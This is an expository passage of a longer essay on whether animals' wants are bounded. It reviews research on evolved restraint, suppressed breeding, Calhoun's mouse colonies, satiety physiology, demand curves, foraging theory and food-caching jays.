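Werfel and Bar-Yam then added to their model a kind of predator that emits a short-range signal when other predators surround it. Its neighbours could evolve to breed more or less in response, and they evolved to breed less when they received the signal and faster when they did not. These signallers drove the predators without signals to extinction. Selfish mutants could not take over, because their offspring clustered in places the mutants had already stripped of prey. Wynne-Edwards had proposed a similar mechanism, with displays serving as the signal.

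A later model, in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015), took restraint to its extreme by letting consumers evolve an inborn risk of death. Longer-lived mutants left more descendants at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations, but then fell behind. In one set of trials, a single consumer whose descendants could evolve this risk took over a population of potentially immortal consumers 2.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.002 percent for an added immortal consumer. In several million trials, immortal consumers never took over a population that had evolved inborn death.

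*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host–Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (2011), which covers the same kind of model, helps explain the delay. A voracious strain's disadvantage develops over many generations, as the strain runs into areas it has already emptied, whereas a typical game-theory model sets that disadvantage in advance. Counting an animal's young, or even its grandchildren, could therefore miss the advantage of restraint altogether.

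The models show that individual selection does not always defeat restraint, but this result depends on particular conditions. Consumers must be able to exhaust their food locally, and they must not travel far. Restraint did not evolve when Werfel and colleagues let offspring disperse over distances that were large compared with the whole grid, or when resources were rich enough to support the fastest consumption and breeding that the model allowed. The second failure matters for what animals would do with more capability, because it means that even evolved restraint may not last if food becomes plentiful. Werfel and colleagues reply that dispersal and resources are normally limited in nature. That is true, but it does not establish that the limits are tight enough in any given species.

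The wasp *Hyposoter horticola* does not meet those conditions, although it appears prudent. In the Åland islands of Finland, it lays its eggs inside the eggs of a butterfly. It finds nearly every egg cluster, uses about a third of the eggs in each, and leaves a mark on the surrounding leaves that deters other wasps. In *The puzzle of partial resource use by a parasitoid wasp*, Montovan, Couchoux and colleagues (2014) first looked for physical limits that might explain why it doesn't use more. A female carries around 550 mature eggs, while a butterfly cluster contains about 150. She can reach the inner eggs as easily as the outer ones, and she leaves within an hour even though the cluster remains usable for at least a day.

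So the wasp could take more, and prudence cannot explain why it doesn't. The wasps fly widely and form one large, well-mixed population, so any host that one female spares is available to the offspring of others. Montovan and colleagues found that leaving is in the female's own interest. The longer she stays, the more often she hits eggs that she has already used, which wastes her effort and can kill her young. Heavily used clusters also attract a second wasp that attacks the first. A model that includes these two effects, which the team measured, accounts for both the small share and the mark. She leaves for much the same reason that Brown's rodents left seed in their trays.

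### Territories and suppressed breeding

Even if animals rarely hold back for the good of the group, they can slow their population's growth by what they do to one another. Ecologists call this *intrinsic regulation*. The red grouse is the best-studied case, and Wynne-Edwards helped start the research in Scotland in the late 1950s.

Male grouse take territories in autumn and attract females to them over the winter. In *The effect of aggressiveness on the population dynamics of a territorial bird* (2003), researchers briefly made males more aggressive in autumn. Fewer young birds joined the breeding population, breeding density fell by 50 percent, and populations that had been growing began to decline. A change in behaviour alone can thus stop a population from growing, even when its food supply stays the same.

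It is uncertain whether male aggression normally causes the population cycles of red grouse. Martínez-Padilla, Redpath and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse*, review sixty years of work and rule out food as the main cause, because better food did not prevent a decline. The main rival explanation is a parasitic worm that reduces the birds' breeding success. On some English estates, gamekeepers caught an estimated 15 to 50 percent of the grouse before an expected crash and dosed them against the worm. The swings in the number of birds shot became smaller but did not disappear. After later experiments, Martínez-Padilla and colleagues concluded that parasites are not necessary for the cycles, and that parasites and aggression affect each other. They don't know what makes the males more aggressive in some years than in others.

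The effect in the 2003 experiment depends entirely on grouse wanting more than they can all have, so it does not show that they stop increasing because they have enough. A male that fails to win a territory has not satisfied its wish to breed, and the winner has not given up anything. Removing the animals that hold territory tests whether the others were excluded or content. Content animals would leave the vacant ground alone, but the fire ants in Florida spread into it and refilled it within two years.

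Mammals keep one another from breeding in less obvious ways. *Bears are simply voles writ large* (Odden, Ims and colleagues, 2014) compares the root vole, which weighs about 50 grams, with the Scandinavian brown bear, whose adult females weigh about 96 kilograms. Females of both species live near their female relatives, and these family clusters keep unrelated females out. As the land fills up, more daughters stay near their mothers, whose presence delays the daughters' breeding. Bear daughters that stayed first bred at 5.2 years on average, compared with 4.3 for those that left. Odden and colleagues suggest that staying is still the better choice in a crowded landscape, because a daughter that leaves has little chance of finding a place to breed.

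Killing of young also slows population growth in both species, mostly after the resident males die. Bear cubs survived less well where people hunted adult males, and the effect lasted about a year and a half after a male's death. A male that kills cubs he did not father brings their mother back into breeding condition sooner and may father her next litter, so the killing looks very little like restraint even though it lowers the population's growth. Odden and colleagues conclude that social structure affects how a species regulates itself more than body size does, but they acknowledge that they have not shown how strong these effects are compared with those of food, weather, predators and hunting.

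Eccard, Jokinen and Ylönen (2011), in *Loss of density-dependence and incomplete control by dominant breeders*, tested how crowding affects suppressed breeding in bank voles. They first examined 38 populations in quarter-hectare enclosures. Of about four females alive in each, roughly three bred, and the others apparently could not because stronger females suppressed them. The researchers then stocked enclosures with five, ten or fifteen females. The share that bred rose from 82 percent at the lowest density to 93 percent at double that density, whereas it should have fallen if the voles were holding back in response to density. At triple density, every surviving female bred in three of the four enclosures, and two thirds did in the fourth.

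The likely reason is that dominant females could not suppress so many rivals. Eccard and colleagues also argue that a vole has no reason to wait for better conditions, because it will probably die before they come. The subordinate females in the experiment bred when they could, but the researchers removed females shortly before they gave birth, so the experiment could not measure how many of the extra young would have survived.

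Exclusion from breeding can be hard to recognise when it works well. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) models ants, bees and wasps whose nestmates police breeding, for instance by destroying workers' eggs. If policing is effective enough, a worker gains nothing by laying and may stop trying. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* makes a similar argument about threats: a subordinate that expects punishment may not breed at all, so the dominant female seldom has to punish anyone. An observer would then see a peaceful group in which most females do not breed, and might easily assume they are content not to.

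Threats do not always have this effect. Dominant banded mongooses evict subordinate females when competition over breeding increases, but *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* found no sign that subordinates hold back to avoid eviction. Holding back would have gained them little, because evicted females that were pregnant could usually return if they lost the litter, and females that were not pregnant were often evicted anyway. Chemical signals may be involved in other species. *A queen odour mediates reproductive suppression in a eusocial mammal* (Khallaf, Hart and colleagues, 2026) traces the suppression of breeding in a mammal colony to the smell of its queen. This finding does not show whether the other females are obeying a threat or helping their relatives.

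### Calhoun's mice

The most famous population to stop growing before it reached its food limit was an indoor colony of mice kept by John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. He put four pairs of mice into a square enclosure with sides of 2.57 metres and walls too high to escape over. The enclosure, which he called Universe 25, had no predators and could supply food for about 9,500 mice, water for about 6,150 and nest space for about 3,840.

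The first litter arrived on day 104, and by day 315 there were 620 mice. Growth then slowed from a doubling every 55 days to one every 145. Mothers wounded their young or drove them out before weaning, and males could no longer defend their territories. The last surviving birth was on day 600, when the population was near its peak of about 2,200. That was 57 percent of the number the nest space could hold and less than a quarter of what the feeders could support. The population then dwindled, and when 27 mice were left, none was younger than 987 days.

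Calhoun blamed the stress of too many social contacts, and many people took the result as a warning about human cities. The writer Gwern Branwen gives reasons to doubt the result in *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* Calhoun published little about these experiments, and judging by the number 25, there were at least 24 others, not all of which collapsed. In one of the earliest, described in *Escaping the Laboratory* (Ramsden and Adams, 2008), Calhoun put five pregnant rats in a quarter-acre outdoor pen in 1947. He calculated that it had room for 5,000, but the population levelled off at about 150 and never exceeded 200 in two years.

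Chance may also have strongly affected what happened in Universe 25. Gwizdałła and Duś (2026), in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated the experiment and had to guess several quantities that Calhoun did not report. Runs with identical settings gave widely different populations, and some died out early. Only a few dozen of the thousands of runs came close to Calhoun's count for day 315. Since Calhoun ran Universe 25 only once, nobody knows how typical its history was.

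Disease and inbreeding are possible causes too. Calhoun's team removed most of the waste every six weeks to two months but never sterilised anything, and an infection could have made the mice infertile. All the mice descended from eight founders, probably of an already inbred strain. Branwen suggests that harmful mutations might have built up, though he doubts there were enough generations. In another of Calhoun's experiments, eight of the healthiest survivors outlived the rest of the colony but still raised no young. Their infertility therefore persisted without the crowd, which is consistent with disease or bad genes, but also with lasting damage from a violent upbringing.

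Branwen found only two partial replications, and neither ended in collapse. Kessler's 1966 populations, started with sixteen pairs of mice from four strains, reached extreme densities. At those densities few females became pregnant and many newborns died, but the populations held steady. In 1971 Hammock's main population settled at a low density, largely because adults ate the young, and it grew back whenever Hammock removed some of the mice.

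These results suggest that crowding in an enclosure slows population growth much more reliably than it causes extinction. None of them required the mice to be satisfied. The males that Calhoun called "the beautiful ones" ate, slept and groomed themselves but never fought or courted. They are the best candidates for contentment, but they cannot have lost interest in mating by having enough of it, because they had never mated. Their motive to breed seems either to have failed to develop or to have broken down. Kessler's mice still had that motive, because they could breed again when he moved them from the crowded enclosures to emptier ones.

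## Why an animal's wants run out

The crowded mice and the excluded grouse stopped breeding without having had enough of anything. Feeding is much better evidence for bounded motive. Animals regularly stop eating while food remains, as the house cats did when they left more than four fifths of theirs. Physiologists know a good deal about what makes animals stop, and ecologists have several explanations of why this behavior evolved. Most of those explanations involve the drawbacks of getting or carrying more, so they also depend on limits to capability.

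### How eating switches off hunger

In mammals, hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells called *AgRP neurons*, after one of the substances they release. They are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. *Brain control of energy homeostasis* (Johansen, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reviews what these cells do. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and stimulating them makes a mouse eat. Mice learn to avoid the stimulation and come to prefer places and flavours they associate with the cells becoming less active, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant.

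The neighbouring *POMC neurons* have the opposite effect. Both groups act on cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus that reduce eating when active. These cells carry a receptor that POMC neurons activate and AgRP neurons block. A mutation that disables the POMC gene causes obesity in animals and people.

Food reduces the activity of AgRP neurons in three stages. Its smell lowers their activity almost at once, but only briefly. Nutrients in the gut lower it more slowly and for longer. The slowest and longest-lasting drop comes when the animal has made up its energy deficit.

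Signals from the gut reach the brain through nerves and blood. The vagus nerve connects the stomach and intestines to the brainstem. *Brain nutrient sensing* reports that some of its fibres respond to the load in the stomach and others to nutrients in the first part of the intestine, at the volumes and rates of a normal meal. The gut wall also releases hormones. *NTS Neural Subtypes and Satiety Pathways* reports that one of them, cholecystokinin, reduces eating by acting on the vagus nerve. Another is GLP-1, which the newer weight-loss drugs imitate. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which stimulates the AgRP neurons. In the brainstem, some cells end a meal when researchers activate them. Some of these pathways also cause nausea, while others reduce eating without any sign of discomfort.

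No gut hormone seems to be solely responsible for making an animal stop eating. Beutler (2026), in *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis*, reports that mice with no GLP-1 receptors eat normal amounts of ordinary food and have a normal weight. Rats with fewer of these receptors on the vagus nerve ate larger meals but ate less often, so their daily total stayed the same. Other signals can probably make up for a missing one, and meal size is partly independent of daily intake.

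Over days and weeks, appetite depends on the body's fat. Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the fat they hold. When an animal loses fat, its leptin level falls, and it gets hungrier and uses less energy. Overfeeding strongly suppresses appetite, but nobody has identified the signal responsible, and the suppression can occur without the leptin pathway. Johansen and colleagues add that the AgRP and POMC system may protect better against a shortage of energy than against a surplus.

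Hunger also varies in strength. *An Ecological Perspective of Reinforcement and Motivation* (Collier and Rovee-Collier, 1983) reports that the rate at which a deprived animal works for food rises linearly with the logarithm of the percentage of weight it has lost. Going from a 5 to a 10 percent loss therefore increases the rate as much as going from 10 to 20 percent. A full animal may still want some foods. After a meal, POMC neurons, which generally reduce appetite, release an opioid that increases the appetite for sugar.

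### Measuring how much is enough

An animal that stops eating may be full, or it may find the next mouthful too much trouble. Researchers separate these possibilities by making animals work for a reward, such as food or a drug, and varying the amount of work required. In one task from *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats*, rats had to press a lever 180 times for each food pellet during the first ten minutes. The requirement then fell every ten minutes, to 90, 45, 15 and finally 5 presses. The hardest stage came first because rats that started with the easiest might have been full before they reached the harder ones.

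A graph of the amount an animal takes at each price is a *demand curve*. Newman and Ferrario (2020), in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*, describe its usual shape. At very low prices the curve is flat, because the animal takes its preferred amount and stops, even when the good is practically free. Above a certain price the amount falls, and eventually it reaches zero. The most common equation for the curve comes from Hursh and Silberberg (2008):

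log Q = log Q₀ + m(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Q is the amount the animal takes at price C, Q₀ is the amount it takes when the good is free, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant m sets how far the amount can fall, and α sets how quickly it falls as the price rises. Multiplying C by Q₀ converts the price of one unit into the price of Q₀ units, so researchers can compare a strong drug with a weak one. When C is zero, the term in brackets is also zero, so Q equals Q₀.

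Newman and Ferrario fitted this equation to data from a male rat that pressed a lever for cocaine. With m set at 4, they obtained an α of about 0.0095 and a Q₀ of 0.40 milligrams, so even for cocaine this rat had an amount at which it stopped. With these values, the equation gives an intake of 0.34 milligrams at 10 presses per milligram, 0.12 at 94 and 0.008 at 1,000. Multiplying intake by presses per milligram gives total work of about 3, 11 and 8 presses. The rat would work hardest at 94 presses per milligram, and if each milligram took more presses than that, it would give up most of the drug.

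The estimate of Q₀ is uncertain because it depends on m, which experimenters usually choose themselves. Changing m from 3 to 5 raises this rat's Q₀ from 0.32 to 0.42 milligrams. The consumption predicted by the equation also never reaches zero. With m at 4, the rat would still take nearly 2 percent of its preferred amount at an infinite price.

Newman and Ferrario propose another curve without these faults. But both curves assume that Q₀ is finite, so a good fit can't show that a want is satiable. The evidence for satiability is that measured intake levels off at low prices. Agent C's intake in the opening model would never level off, because it rises a hundredfold whenever the price falls tenfold. Agent B's intake rises so slowly as the price falls that, over a narrow range of prices, B would be easy to mistake for a satiable agent.

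Researchers can also measure how strongly an animal wants different things by making them harder to reach. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, gave eight male and eight female mink an ordinary farm cage each, with access to seven other compartments. One had a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. The other six each had a second nest, a raised platform, new objects every day, toys, a tunnel or nothing. To enter a compartment, the mink had to push through a one-way door. The doors had no added weight in the first week, and the researchers then added 250 grams each week until the load reached 1.25 kilograms.

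Mason and colleagues measured the value of each compartment in four ways. They recorded the total effort the mink spent on it and the heaviest door they would push to reach it. They also calculated the *consumer surplus*, which is the area under the demand curve, and the *elasticity* of demand, which is the slope of visits against door weight on logarithmic scales. Doubling the door's weight halves the number of visits if the slope is −1, but reduces them by only 13 percent if it is −0.2. The pool came first on all four measures.

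The researchers then shut the mink out of the pool for a day, and the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose by 34 percent. A day without food raised it by 50 percent, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Losing the second nest or the empty compartment did not raise cortisol.

These mink had as much food as they wanted, and breeders had kept their ancestors in captivity for over seventy generations, yet they still wanted to swim. An animal has many wants, and it can keep working for one after it has satisfied another. This does not show that the wish to swim is endless, because a strong unmet drive can run out quickly once the animal can act on it.

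### Why it can pay to stop

In *Theory of Feeding Strategies* (1971), the ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished two kinds of feeder. A *time minimizer* needs a certain amount of food and leaves the most descendants by getting it as quickly as possible, because it has better uses for the rest of its time. A male that has to guard a territory may be close to this type. An *energy maximizer* leaves the most descendants by taking in as much energy as it can in the time available. A female that can turn extra food into extra eggs may be close to this type.

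Time minimizers and energy maximizers respond differently when food becomes easier to get. Suppose one of each finds 12.5 units of food an hour and feeds for eight hours a day, getting 100 units. The time minimizer stops because it needs only 100 units, while the energy maximizer stops because it has run out of time. If food becomes ten times easier to find, the time minimizer still eats 100 units and finishes in 48 minutes. The energy maximizer still feeds for eight hours and eats 1,000 units, if its body can process that much.

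Many foragers also work less hard than they could. Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) note in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* that measured strategies often come close to maximising energy gained per unit of energy spent, rather than net gain per hour. An animal that spends 4 units of energy an hour to gain 10 has a net gain of 6, and gains 2.5 units for each unit it spends. One that works less hard, spending 2 to gain 6, has a net gain of only 4 but gains 3 units for each unit it spends.

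Animals that feed in these ways may have a lot of spare time. In *Time resources and laziness in animals*, Herbers (1981) proposed a model to explain why so many of them are idle for much of the day. In this model, feeding works like a thermostat. The animal starts looking for food when it feels hungry and stops when it is full, without working out the best use of its time. A simplified version has two states, resting and feeding. Let h be the chance per hour that a resting animal becomes hungry, and s the chance per hour that a feeding animal becomes full. In the long run, the animal spends a share h/(h + s) of its time feeding. If h is 0.1 and s is 0.3, this share is a quarter. If food becomes easier to find and s doubles, the share falls to a seventh. Herbers analysed three more detailed cases and found that, for many combinations of activity and food supply, animals would spend less than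 half their time looking for food.

Wild carnivores seem to be full much of the time. *When carnivores are "full and lazy"* (Jeschke, 2007) compared the energy needs of 16 species of birds and mammals with the rate at which they killed prey, and estimated that they were full 88 percent of the time on average. Food can still limit their numbers, because a few weeks of hunger may determine how many animals survive the year.

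Idleness is weaker evidence of contentment than it seems. The National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane* quotes Herbers's definition of laziness as "the lack of functional significance for idle periods". By that definition, a resting animal may not be lazy, because it may be saving energy, hiding from its enemies or digesting. Most animals take longer to digest a meal than to catch and eat it, so a lion asleep beside a carcass may have reached the limit of what its gut can handle, which is a limit on capability.

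An animal can store some surplus food as fat, but fat has drawbacks, which are easiest to see in small birds in winter. A bird lives through each long night on its reserves and starves if they are too small. But a heavier bird takes off more slowly, and it has to spend more time feeding where hawks can catch it.

To see how these dangers set a target, let f be a bird's fat in grams. Say that its daily risk of starving is 0.02e^(−f), and that each gram of fat adds 0.001 to the daily risk that a hawk catches it. The total risk is lowest when one more gram would increase the second risk by as much as it reduced the first:

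0.02e^(−f) = 0.001, so f = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 grams

If each gram adds only half as much danger from hawks, the best reserve rises to ln 40, or 3.7 grams. If food instead becomes so reliable that the risk of starving falls to a tenth of what it was, the bird needs less reserve, and the best amount drops to ln 2, or 0.7 grams. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an improvement in capability can favour wanting either more or less.

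As this account predicts, British great tits carried less weight in winter when sparrowhawks were common than in years when the hawks were scarce (Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, 1995).

Animals also have a ceiling on how much energy they can use. Few can sustain more than about seven times their resting rate for weeks, even with plenty of food. Biologists disagree about whether the bottleneck is the gut, the tissues that use the energy or the body's ability to get rid of heat. Heat seems to matter in mice. Król, Murphy and Speakman's *Limits to sustained energy intake* (2007) reports that shaved nursing mice ate more and produced more milk than unshaved ones. An animal at its ceiling can only store extra food as fat, so a larger appetite would expose it to the dangers of fat without giving it more young.

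### Wanting without satiation

Experiments on the brain suggest that wanting and satiation are at least partly separate processes. If they were a single process, the limit on a want could not be removed without removing the want itself.

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a short burst of current. With the electrodes in certain places, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) then gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current so often that they starved, while rats with electrodes in another region, the septum, still got enough food. The current acts directly on the brain's reward system and puts nothing in the stomach, so the signals that normally end a meal never arrive.

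These rats kept wanting more bursts of stimulation, but they did not want ever stronger ones. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same stimulation, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for several hours.

The body's needs also affect the reward system. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when experimenters stimulated its brain also eagerly pressed a lever for the stimulation, and that depriving rats of food often made them press much more. The system therefore seems to respond to hunger under normal conditions, and the electrode bypasses whatever usually quietens it.

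Brain damage can also raise the amount an animal eats. Damage to the middle of the hypothalamus makes rats overeat and grow obese, while damage further to the side makes them stop eating. In the 1950s many researchers drew the overly simple conclusion that the brain has one centre for hunger and another for satiety. The overeating rats keep some restraint, and their weight eventually levels off at a higher value than before. Miller, Bailey and Stevenson found in 1950 that these rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available but did less work to get it when work was required. Their demand curve would have a higher Q₀ and a steeper fall. The amount that satisfies an animal and the effort it will make can therefore change in opposite directions.

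The loss of leptin has an even larger effect. Mice of the *ob/ob* strain eat enormously and become very fat. Before anyone had identified leptin, Douglas Coleman surgically joined the blood supply of *ob/ob* mice to that of another obese strain, *db/db*. *Hypothalamic obesity* recounts how he showed that *ob/ob* mice lacked a substance that *db/db* mice had in excess but could not respond to. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found the faulty leptin gene in 1994, and leptin treatment reverses the overeating. It also works for the few people whose leptin gene is faulty, according to *Hypothalamic regulation of energy homeostasis*.

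The hunger of an *ob/ob* mouse may be a normal response to a false signal of starvation, rather than the result of a missing off switch. Low leptin normally signals starvation, so a mouse without leptin is in the same hormonal state as one that has no fat left. Overeating is also only part of the cause of its obesity. *Navigating the Strengths and Constraints of Mouse Models in Obesity Research* reports that *ob/ob* mice become obese even when experimenters limit them to the amount that normal mice eat.

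Adding leptin does not reliably remove hunger in people who already make it. In *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure*, lean volunteers fasted for 72 hours. At the next meal, they ate 17 percent less with leptin than with a placebo, but still more than normal. *Central leptin pathways in metabolic homeostasis* explains that in most people with obesity, leptin is already high and has lost much of its effect.

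Predators sometimes show a similar separation in the wild. In 1972 the zoologist Hans Kruuk introduced the term *surplus killing* for kills from which neither the predator nor its offspring or group members eat anything, a definition Stuart quotes in *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*. Surplus killing tends to happen when the prey cannot escape. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* describes two wolves that killed 40 reindeer in Sweden within two weeks, eight of them on one night of heavy snow in December 1973. The tracks suggested that the wolves had killed most of the reindeer without a chase.

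Kruuk proposed that a full stomach stops a predator from searching for prey but not from killing an animal within easy reach. This is normally enough to limit the killing, because healthy prey seldom stay within reach of a predator that isn't hunting.

Some of these kills may be useful to the predator. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* argues that killing extra prey benefits a fox when food is unpredictable, as long as the fox can come back for the bodies. The wolves killed more than usual, but they did not eat all 40 reindeer, so their appetite for meat still had its usual limit.

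### How selection fits wants to costs

The model from the opening can show how the past downsides of getting food become a limit on how much an animal wants. Suppose R units of food add 3√R to an animal's number of descendants, as in Agent C's curve, and that for a million years getting each unit subtracts 1. An animal then leaves the most descendants if it stops at 2.25 units. It does not have to weigh benefits against downsides to do this, because an appetite that switches off at 2.25 units has the same result.

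If food becomes ten times easier to get, the animal still takes 2.25 units, so in a test it looks like Agent A, although 225 units would now give it the most descendants. If food stays easy to get, animals with larger appetites will leave more young, and over many generations the amount that satisfies their hunger will move towards 225 units. The test correctly showed that the first animals' motive was bounded, but the bound was at 2.25 units because food used to be harder to get. To the extent that real drives evolved like this, bounded motive is partly a product of bounded capability.

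Some wants are satiable because having too much is harmful, however easy the good is to get. A lizard that could warm itself without effort would still have to stop before it overheated, and too much water or salt can kill. Food is limited both by the danger of getting more, as when an animal leaves cover to feed, and by the harm of having more, as when extra weight slows a bird's escape. Better ways of finding food would reduce only the danger of getting it.

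Having more can stop being harmful when an animal's circumstances change, and this may have happened to humans. According to the *drifty gene* hypothesis, which Johansen and colleagues prefer to the older idea that famines selected for fatness, the risk of being eaten once kept our ancestors' body fat below an upper limit. Humans have had little to fear from predators for about the last two million years, so selection stopped removing mutations that weakened this limit. The mutations then spread or vanished by chance, which would explain why some people gain weight much more easily than others. When researchers overfed pairs of identical twins, the twins in each pair gained similar amounts of weight, but the gains varied at least threefold between pairs.

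The twin results show that genes matter, but they can't show that predators once set the limit. Diet also affects how well satiation works. After mice have eaten a high-fat diet, ordinary food no longer fully relieves the unpleasant state that hunger neurons produce. Foods that combine fat and sugar promote overeating and activate the reward system more strongly than fat or sugar alone. A limit that worked on ancestral foods may therefore fail on new ones even if the genes haven't changed.

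An animal's wants also probably match only loosely what it loses by pursuing them. Colgan (1989), in *Ecology of motivation*, lists reasons why behaviour may fall short of the optimum, including that the optimum shifts with the seasons or over longer periods, and that an animal's senses and body limit how flexibly it can respond. A drive may therefore suit conditions that no longer exist, or suit the average of several conditions without exactly suiting any of them.

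Selection has greatly increased the appetite of meat chickens within decades. Farmers have bred them for fast growth while feeding them and keeping predators away, so a huge appetite does a bird much less harm than it would in the wild. Breeding hens and cocks now eat so much when allowed to that farmers have to ration their food to keep them healthy and fertile.

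## Whether animals can act on needs they do not yet feel

A meal removes the hunger an animal feels now, but not the hunger it will feel next week. If the animal could take next week's hunger into account, it would have a reason to keep gathering food after it was full. So animals may stop for a third reason, besides being unable to get more or having had enough: they cannot represent any need beyond the present one.

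The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set it out in 1997, drawing on earlier work by Doris Bischof-Köhler. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* gives the example of someone who buys a week's groceries when not hungry. A hungry rat may find a good route through a maze, but only to relieve hunger it already has. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain that the hypothesis became the standard test of foresight because, if an animal can experience a future situation in imagination, the drives that belong to that situation should affect what it does now.

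Suppose an animal needs one unit of food a day and will find none after today. Let h be the number of future days whose needs it can act on. If gathering takes almost no effort and the food keeps, the animal takes 1 + h units. An animal with h = 0 eats one unit and leaves the rest, while an animal with h = 100 takes 101 units, even though one unit a day satisfies either animal's hunger.

An animal with perfect foresight would stop too, because stored food rots and thieves take it. Say that each stored unit has a 90 percent chance of lasting through each day, that a unit is worth 1 on the day the animal needs it, and that gathering it costs 0.1. Storing food for day k is then worthwhile as long as

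0.9^k > 0.1

which holds for up to 21 days. If the cost of gathering falls to 0.01, it holds for up to 43 days. The animal with h at 0 takes one unit at either cost.

### Storing food without foresight

Many animals gather far more than they can eat at once. Jays and nutcrackers hide nuts and insects in thousands of places and recover most of them hours, days or months later, according to *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023). Jays store mainly in seasons when food is plentiful.

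Selection can produce this behaviour without foresight. If birds with an urge to hide nuts in autumn survived the winter more often, the urge would spread even if no bird knew that winter was coming. Each bird would simply want to hide the nut in front of it. Western scrub-jays that have no suitable food will hide stones.

How long scrub-jays must wait to recover their food also seems to make little difference to how they store it. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, gave eight birds mealworms and three trays to hide them in. One tray always came back after 1 hour, another after 25 hours and the third after 49. Mealworms spoil quickly and other jays steal stored food, so a bird that expected these delays should have favoured the first tray. The birds used all three about equally. In a second experiment,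 with a single tray, they hid about five worms each whether it came back after 7 minutes or 26 hours. The birds may never have learned the delays, but then they were storing food without knowing when they would get it back.

An inherited urge to store can therefore make an animal keep gathering food well after it stops being hungry, so such gathering isn't evidence of foresight. To show foresight, researchers need to see an animal change how it stores food based on what it has learned about a particular future.

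### Breakfast for a scrub-jay

In 2007, Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried to show that animals can act on needs they do not yet feel. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six consecutive mornings, each scrub-jay had access to one of two compartments. For the first two hours, one compartment had food and the other did not. The bird could eat freely for the rest of the day. The food was powdered so that the bird could not hide it. On the sixth evening, the researchers gave the bird whole food items and opened both compartments.

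*Time in mind*, a review of research on animals' sense of time, reports that the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The birds had already eaten that evening, so they were not hungry when they stored the food. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food for breakfast, and the birds preferred to stock each one with the food it had lacked.

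*Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) concludes that these results contradict the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The review describes the birds as storing food every night, which would have let them learn from the consequences. But Amodio and colleagues say the birds could store food only once, at the end, and much of the experiment's strength as evidence depends on this.

In 2007, Correia and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays store the food they want now or the food they will want later. A jay that has filled up on one food wants less of it but still wants others. The researchers fed the birds either peanuts or dog kibble before they stored food, and the other before they recovered it. Thom and Clayton report that the birds stored less of the food they were full of in the first trial, but in the second and third trials switched to storing the food they would want later, even though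 they were full of it at the time. Cheke and Clayton reported similar behaviour in Eurasian jays in 2012.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the scrub-jays had not come to prefer storing the food that would become more desirable.

Even if the birds did switch, they may have done so without thinking ahead. A jay that comes back to its store and finds food it wants might remember hiding that food, and so become more likely to hide it again. This requires a good memory but no idea of the future. It would explain why the birds switched only after the first trial, but not Raby's result, because Raby's birds had no earlier stores to learn from.

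The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a different explanation for the behaviour of Raby's birds. Jays may tend to spread each kind of food evenly by hiding it where they have come across the least of it, which would protect a store against thieves who raid only one place. American crows feeding at walnut trees seem to do something similar. Observers saw them carry nuts up to two kilometres away and never saw them hide any near the trees.

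### Planning, even spreading or neither

Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which Eurasian jays would hide food in one place if they were planning ahead and in another if they were spreading it evenly. The team included Nicola Clayton, who had also worked on the 2007 experiments. Each bird visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, and in one version of the test it found food every other day. A bird that found food on days 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, visited the first compartment on days 1, 4 and 7, so it found food there on two of three visits. A bird that spreads food evenly should avoid storing it there. But if the pattern continued, the bird would find no food when it returned to the first compartment on day 10, so a bird that plans should store some there.

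The six birds neither spread their food evenly nor planned where to hide it. Of the nine statistical models the researchers compared, the one in which the compartment made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for even spreading and 0.002 for planning. Another version of the experiment, with two foods, also supported neither explanation, although two of its six birds stored one item or none.

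The test was harder than Raby's because the birds had to follow two overlapping cycles and spent 15 minutes in a compartment instead of two hours. Amodio and colleagues accept that they could have missed a modest effect with only six birds that each stored once, but they think a very large one is unlikely.

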